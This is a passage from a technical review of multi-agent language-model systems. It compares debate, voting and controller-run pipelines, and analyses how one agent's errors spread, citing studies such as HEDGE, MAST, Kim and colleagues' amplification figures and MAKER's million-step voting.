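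These agents all read the same question, so they had no facts to exchange. In a second test, agents with different evidence had to choose one of four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, the decoy, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. An agent relying only on the criteria it saw would tend to pick the decoy, but the evidence as a whole pointed to the right candidate.

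| System | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 777 | 92.5% |
| Vote among the five agents | 3,965 | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 calls, each with part of the evidence | 23,002 | 1.0% |
| Debate | 23,604 | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 34,819 | 24.8% |

Debate beat voting, which got worse with more votes because most of them went to the decoy. But debate did worse than guessing (25 percent) and no better than a debate with irrelevant messages. In the transcripts, all five agents mentioned all their private criteria on only 6 percent of the questions. When all five agents named the decoy, an agent abandoned it 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.0 percent when the messages were about other questions.

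A single call with all the evidence was about five times as accurate as the debate and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. When the evidence fits into one prompt, a controller should put it there. When it doesn't fit, a pipeline can address the agents' failure to share evidence by requiring each one to list its evidence in a fixed format, though the experiment didn't test this.

It also used one small model for its main results. In a smaller run of 50 questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model trained to reason at length, answered every question correctly when given all the evidence and none correctly when the evidence was split among debating agents. The other agents couldn't read 94 percent of its text because it was private reasoning. Frontier models may share evidence better, but those that reason mostly in private could have the same problem.

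### Other ways that exchange could help

Debate might also do better with an outside check. At the earlier rates, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, a round that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 would leave 78 right. If a verifier accepted 90 percent of the good changes and 20 percent of the bad ones, the round would repair 5.4 answers and spoil 1.6, leaving about 84 right. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's condition, this verifier could accept as many as two thirds of the bad changes before the round did net harm. One debate on Python tasks split the information among the agents and used a verifier. It gained 8.7 points over the placebo, but with only 80 tasks the interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8.

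Using different models could help if they make different mistakes. Mixing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B made the agents' errors less alike, but it raised the accuracy of a vote by only 0.3 points. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks, but had no advantage over a vote among nine answers. Both methods make nine calls, but the debate also requires extra reading, which the cost formula puts at another 12*r* samples, so it used more compute without improving accuracy over the vote. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent with the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Wunderlich and colleagues, whose study favours multi-agent methods, also got their best debate results with two rounds.

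### Controlling what debaters remember

If wrong messages mislead agents, a program could remove them before the next round. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to do this with three agents and two rounds. In one, the model labels each earlier answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the program drops the rejected ones. In the other, the program keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model found the text.

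Their argument assumes that an agent that reads *N* wrong answers is right with probability e^(−α*N*). If α is 0.3, one wrong answer lowers the probability to 74 percent and three lower it to 41 percent. Under this formula, removing wrong answers always helps. But the formula is too optimistic in making an agent certain to be right when it reads no wrong answers. A real filter also sometimes removes right answers.

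The results below use the perplexity filter and give the percentage of problems solved. The vote is among six independent answers, and the debate also uses six model calls.

| Model | Benchmark | Vote of six | Debate | Masked debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 82.0 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
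| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 44.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |

Masking recovered most of the points that debate had lost on MATH with the Qwen maths model, and it reduced token use by about 30 percent. But it rarely did more than narrow the gap in score between debate and the vote, which usually used about half as many tokens as unmasked debate. With QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, masking lowered the score on MATH from 79.2 to 75.0 percent.

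The exception in the table is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, for which debate beat the vote by eight points on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Choi and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found that the vote did better, scoring 94.0 percent against 88.7 for a two-round debate. Working alone, the model scored 87.1 percent in their study but only 64.8 percent in Tian and colleagues'. This fits the idea that discussion helps weaker agents more, but the two studies also used different prompts and numbers of agents.

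*HEDGE* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) replaces the growing transcript with a selective memory that all the agents share. A model splits each response into single claims, and a small trained network decides whether to store each claim, hold it back for later or drop it. The program groups related claims and records whether one supports, refutes or depends on another. When an agent looks something up, it receives at most 24 claims and the links between them. In one example, the agents ruled out a candidate for a company's founder, and the stored reason kept them from proposing that person again. This is negative memory used within a single debate instead of between attempts.

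HEDGE beat the other multi-agent systems on all seven benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, it was on average 5.0 points more accurate than the best of them. On ConflictQA, where sources contradict each other, it scored 57.8 percent in 5.7 rounds, compared with 49.6 percent in 9.2 rounds for the best rival memory method. When it stored every claim, it scored 51.7 percent, so much of the gain comes from choosing which claims to keep.

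This is stronger evidence for one kind of debate memory over another than for debate over a single model. Abaskohi and colleagues' single models did surprisingly badly. GPT-5.4 solved only 57.1 percent of MATH500, while in the ReTreVal experiments the older and smaller Qwen 2.5 32B solved 77.2 percent of a benchmark with the same name in a single pass. Abaskohi and colleagues' prompts or scoring may therefore have held the single models back. Their main results also don't compare HEDGE with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

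### Debate against a pipeline at equal cost

None of these studies compares debate, at equal total compute, with a controller-run pipeline that has a verifier and retries. The closest is Tran and Kiela's experiment with equal caps on thinking tokens, which included a debate and a planned sequence of steps, but the sequence had no verifier or retries. In the debate, two agents answer, criticise each other and pass the results to a third. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate beat the sequence in seven of the eight pairings of model and benchmark, and by 3.4 points on average over all eight. The largest gap was on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where debate scored 47.0 percent and the sequence 39.2 percent.

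One baseline in the HEDGE experiments is closer to the running example: Reflexion, the retry loop with written lessons. On average over the seven benchmarks, plain debate was 0.7 points more accurate than Reflexion with GPT-4o-mini and 0.7 points less accurate with Qwen3.5-27B. Abaskohi and colleagues didn't hold the two methods to the same budget, so these results suggest at most that neither is far ahead on questions with short answers.

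Proofs suit a pipeline better than debate, because a checker may recognise a correct proof even when provers rarely write one. Suppose the problem and a proof each take 500 tokens, a check reads both and writes 250 more, the check is reliable, and a prover succeeds 10 percent of the time. Five agents debating for two rounds use 20,000 tokens to write ten proofs, or 32,500 with checks. If the revised proofs are no better than fresh ones and the attempts are independent, at least one proof is correct 65 percent of the time. The same number of tokens allows 14 separate attempts with checks, which succeed 77 percent of the time. Debate would match this only if reading one another's proofs raised the agents' success rate in the second round from 10 to about 17 percent. None of these studies measured that rate for proofs.

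## How far does one agent's mistake spread?

Error containment is how well a system keeps one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. In a debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer, so one mistake can reach the whole group in a single round. A mistake in a pipeline goes only where the controller sends it.

### Routes and barriers

Suppose we extend the running example so that a planner splits the theorem into lemmas, a prover works on each one, a verifier judges the result, and the program keeps a library of lemmas for later attempts.

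| Route | Example | Possible barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | A prover leaves a condition out of its lemma, and the next prover uses the lemma where it doesn't hold | A fixed format that asks for conditions; a check by the receiving agent |
| Shared memory | A false lemma enters the library, and later provers cite it | A strict gate on what the library admits; a label showing where each lemma came from |
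| Wrong plan | The plan relies on a false lemma that nobody can prove | A limit on attempts per plan; an agent that can change the plan |
| Wrong verdict | The verifier accepts a false proof, and the run ends | A proof checker, an expert, or a second verifier that makes different mistakes |

A wrong plan usually only wastes attempts, but a wrong acceptance ends the run with a wrong answer. A wrong rejection wastes one attempt, and if the program stores the objection, later provers may avoid a correct step because of it. Memory can also carry errors in other unexpected ways. In VIVA LA VIDA, for example, lemmas from the reviewers' objections ended up in the library.

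The survey by Qi and colleagues lists four kinds of handoff failure: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. In a proof, a missing condition would be a data gap. Referential drift would occur if *n* meant any integer to the agent that wrote a lemma and a positive integer to the agent that used it.

Sometimes the program can't read an agent's message. AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task, needs its model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) found that formatting errors caused 22 to 57 percent of AgentVerse's failures with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, depending on the benchmark. A typed return value with retries blocks most of these errors, but it checks only the form of a message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced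 a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

An agent that produces nothing useful can be harmless if no other agent depends on it. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents share findings and none has an assigned job. Seven working agents scored 19.4 percent on a set of web-research questions, and adding an eighth that always returned error messages did not change the score. In VIVA LA VIDA, by contrast, one verifier that returned nothing usable could block every proof. Neither case shows what happens when an agent returns a false but plausible result, which is the harder problem.

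### A classification of failures

Cemri and colleagues built the best-known classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it now sorts 1,642 run records from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, and a language model assigned the labels. The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

- System design issues, such as a faulty description of the task or of an agent's role.
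- Misalignment between agents, such as a breakdown in communication.
- Task verification failures, such as an inadequate check of the output.

The groups roughly match the routes above. A faulty role description acts like a wrong plan, misalignment happens at handoffs, and poor verification lets a wrong verdict through. But the classification covers what went wrong in a run, not how many agents adopted the error, so designers can't use it to determine which route spreads mistakes furthest.

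According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models alone won't remove all of these failures. They compare such systems to organisations, where capable people can still fail if the structure is bad. Stronger models do remove some failures, including many of the broken workflows in Liu, Huang and colleagues' tests of office procedures. But a stronger verifier would not have fixed a gate that recorded a service error as a rejection.

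### Planting an error and following it

The most direct way to measure spread is to insert an error and see what changes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, did this with six kinds of workflow, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. They used three Qwen models and questions from HotpotQA, and put the error either into the input that all the agents share or into the input of a single agent.

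An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. When the shared input was wrong, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent for the mesh with the 14-billion-parameter model, but only from 34 to 28 percent for a workflow with a feedback loop.

An error in the shared input reaches every agent at the start, so none has a correct version to compare it with. An error given to one agent has to get past others that still have good information. For a proof pipeline, this is a reason to check the problem statement and the shared lemma library more strictly than any single message. The small losses from single-agent errors are less reassuring than they look, because the 14-billion-parameter model answered only about a third of the questions correctly in these two workflows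 even without a planted error, which left few correct answers to lose.

The experiments also address how to find the agent that caused a failure. A prover's work may look bad only because the plan it received was bad. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract from each agent's decline the part that the decline of the agents before it would explain:

own decline = observed decline − Σ (carry-over rate × decline of each earlier agent)

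Suppose the planner's score falls by 0.5 and the prover's by 0.4, and a drop in the planner's score usually lowers the prover's by 70 percent as much. Subtracting that effect (0.35) leaves the prover with a decline of only 0.05 of its own, so the planner is the likelier cause. When the researchers disabled one agent, this method identified it 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when they compared the agents' changes without the subtraction. In a related test, restoring the role prompt of only the agent the method picked raised accuracy from 17 to 31 percent, close to the undamaged system's 32 percent.

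*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the share of agents that adopt a false claim. An agent counts as adopting the claim if its output states or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. By the end of the runs, adoption had reached 100 percent in networks with a central agent, 98 percent in decentralised networks, 92 percent in layered networks, and 82 percent in layered networks that also allowed sideways messages.

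They model this as an infection. Let β be the chance that reading one message makes an agent adopt the claim, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. The claim grows from a small start if

βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages can circulate. If *n* agents all read one another, ρ is *n* − 1. For decentralised networks, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With three such agents, βρ is 0.74, about 30 times δ, so each agent would have to drop the claim in roughly three rounds out of four to stop it growing.

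In a pipeline that passes messages only forward, ρ is zero, so a false claim can't circulate, but it can still reach later agents. At β = 0.92, the value fitted for layered networks, it would survive four handoffs 72 percent of the time. Cross-attempt memory adds a path back, because the prover starts the next attempt with a note written at the end of the previous one.

These adoption rates can be compatible with the small losses Yu and colleagues found from an error in one agent's input, because a claim that every agent accepts need not change the final answer. The two studies also used different tasks and models, and Xie and colleagues let agents reuse one another's messages over several rounds. They built a plug-in that traces each claim to its origin and intervenes before the claim spreads. It kept the false claim from prevailing in at least 89 percent of runs.

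### What "17 times" means

Many discussions of this subject cite a figure from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim and colleagues, that errors grow 17.2 times with independent agents and 4.4 times with centralised ones. The experiments behind it compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts:

- Independent agents work without communicating, and a final step combines their results.
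- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

The orchestrator is a language model. The results therefore say nothing about an ordinary program in the same position.

The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each combining one design, one model and one benchmark. The latest version covers 260 and adds two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and Terminal-Bench (working at a command line), to the original four, which cover financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, web research and office tasks. The average effect of using a team instead of one agent moved from −3.5 percent to −0.3 percent. The effect varies widely between tasks, as the success rates below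 show (in percent).

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft planning) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |

Financial questions divide well because one agent can study revenue while another studies costs, and neither needs the other's result until the end. The centralised team's gain of about 81 percent on these questions is the largest in the study. In PlanCraft, each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, and every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. In a proof, independent lemmas can go to separate provers, but a single long derivation is closer to PlanCraft.

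Teams also helped less where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, which was the study's most robust statistical result. The study's formula for choosing a design was less dependable on newer models. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models tested later, but a centralised or decentralised team did better for each of them.

Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial on average, but the total token budgets weren't equal. The centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent but had less than a third as much success per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total.

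Their definition of error amplification is

*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(one agent)

where *E* is the probability of failure. If the team fails twice as often as one agent, *A* is 2. They distinguish a version measured on finished tasks from one measured on traces, the written records of what agents did during a run. The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams come from the traces, as do 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid ones.

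The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks. In the same table, the single agent succeeded 46.6 percent of the time and failed 53.4 percent, so even a team that always failed would have an *A* of only 1.9. Independent agents failed 63.0 percent of the time, which gives 1.18, and the centralised team failed 53.7 percent, which gives 1.01. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which quotes the 17.2 and the 4.4, derives a related limit. If agents work on separate subtasks and make independent errors, the ratio can't exceed the number of agents, which is three here.

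The study's counts of factual errors don't fit the trace figures either. Independent agents made 4.6 percent more factual errors than one agent, not 17 times as many. Designs in which agents or an orchestrator check results made 22.7 percent fewer on average, so a centralised team reduced factual errors by this measure but amplified them in the trace figures. The effect of using a team also varied with the kind of error. Centralised teams left out needed context in 8.3 percent of cases, against 15.8 to 25.2 percent for one agent, but hybrid teams accumulated slightly more numerical errors than one agent.

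Amplification also doesn't measure how far an error spreads. Independent agents never read one another's work, so an error can't pass between them and can only enter the combined result. Unlike Yu and colleagues, the researchers didn't plant errors and track them.

The latest version gives the trace figures much less weight as an explanation. After Kim and colleagues controlled for the other features of each design, amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance, although it did interact with how well the single agent performed. Each design has one amplification value, used for every benchmark, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else about that design. The table is also presented as covering all six benchmarks, but its success rates equal the averages of the original four. The study supports the claim that checking reduces factual errors, but not the claim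 that removing the checks multiplies failures by 17.

### Planner, executor and critic

Another way to study containment is to record whether the answer is right at every stage, as *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) does for 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised exams. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. A "repair" turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a "harm" does the reverse.

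| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Later stages corrected more answers than they made wrong in every case. The percentages look small because they are almost certainly shares of all questions, not of the wrong answers. GPT-4o as planner got 40 percent of the exam questions wrong, but after Claude and then Gemini had worked on them, only 9 percent were wrong, so the later stages must have corrected about three quarters of the planner's mistakes. By a similar estimate, Claude as executor corrected more than half of the wrong answers it received and made well under 1 percent of the right ones wrong.

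Barrak concludes that the planner matters most because most uncorrected errors begin there. This result follows partly from the study's rule for assigning errors, under which an error counts as the planner's if the planner is wrong and neither later agent gets the answer right, even though all three failed. The planner in this study also gives a full answer, so it acts as a first solver. Its mistakes are easier to correct than a bad plan for a proof, because the executor can solve the question again.

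The study also compares a plain chain of three calls with an "accountable" version that passes answers on in a structured format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions was 61.4 percent in the plain chain and 97.6 percent in the accountable version. But Claude's answers as planner in the accountable version were already right about 96 percent of the time, before any handoff. Most of the gain must therefore come from better instructions or a better format for the first answer, rather than from stopping errors spreading between agents.

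The best three-stage pipeline beat the best single model, Gemini, by about one point at most. Gemini alone scored 92.4 percent on the exams, 99.2 percent on programming and 84.5 percent on logic.

### Small steps and votes

Pipelines can also stop an error at the step where it occurs. Without this, a run of a million steps, each correct 99 percent of the time, has essentially no chance of being free of errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues present MAKER, a system that completed a run of this length without errors. It solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. In an earlier test, leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks,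 or 31 to 63 moves.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent, which sees only what it needs for that move and returns the move and the resulting position. The program asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It then passes the accepted position to the next agent and never shows any agent the rejected answers. The program also discards replies with warning signs, such as a broken format, before counting votes, because an agent that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

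If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ)

The worst case is when all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, since scattered mistakes would take longer to build a lead. The table uses *p* = 0.99. The average number of votes comes from the standard formula for this kind of race.

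| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that a million steps are all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Less accurate models need more votes, but the number is still feasible. At 90 percent accuracy per vote, a lead of eight gives about a 98 percent chance of a perfect run and takes ten votes per step.

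The calculation holds only if every step is about equally easy. An average accuracy of 99 percent could mean that each step goes wrong once in a hundred tries, which voting fixes, or that one step in a hundred always goes wrong, which voting can't fix. If the model gives the right answer to some step only 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins 23 percent of the time when a lead of three votes is required and 16 percent when a lead of four is required. Meyerson and colleagues state that the right answer must be likely to appear and that no wrong answer may be more likely.

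The method also assumes that someone has already divided the task into steps and, like self-consistency, that a program can tell when two answers are the same. The Towers of Hanoi meets both conditions, since each move is a disk and two pegs. In a proof, choosing the next step is much of the work, and votes could split among several good steps without giving any a clear lead. If the proof is in a formal language, a proof checker works better than voting, since it rejects an invalid step after one check, however many times the model proposes it.
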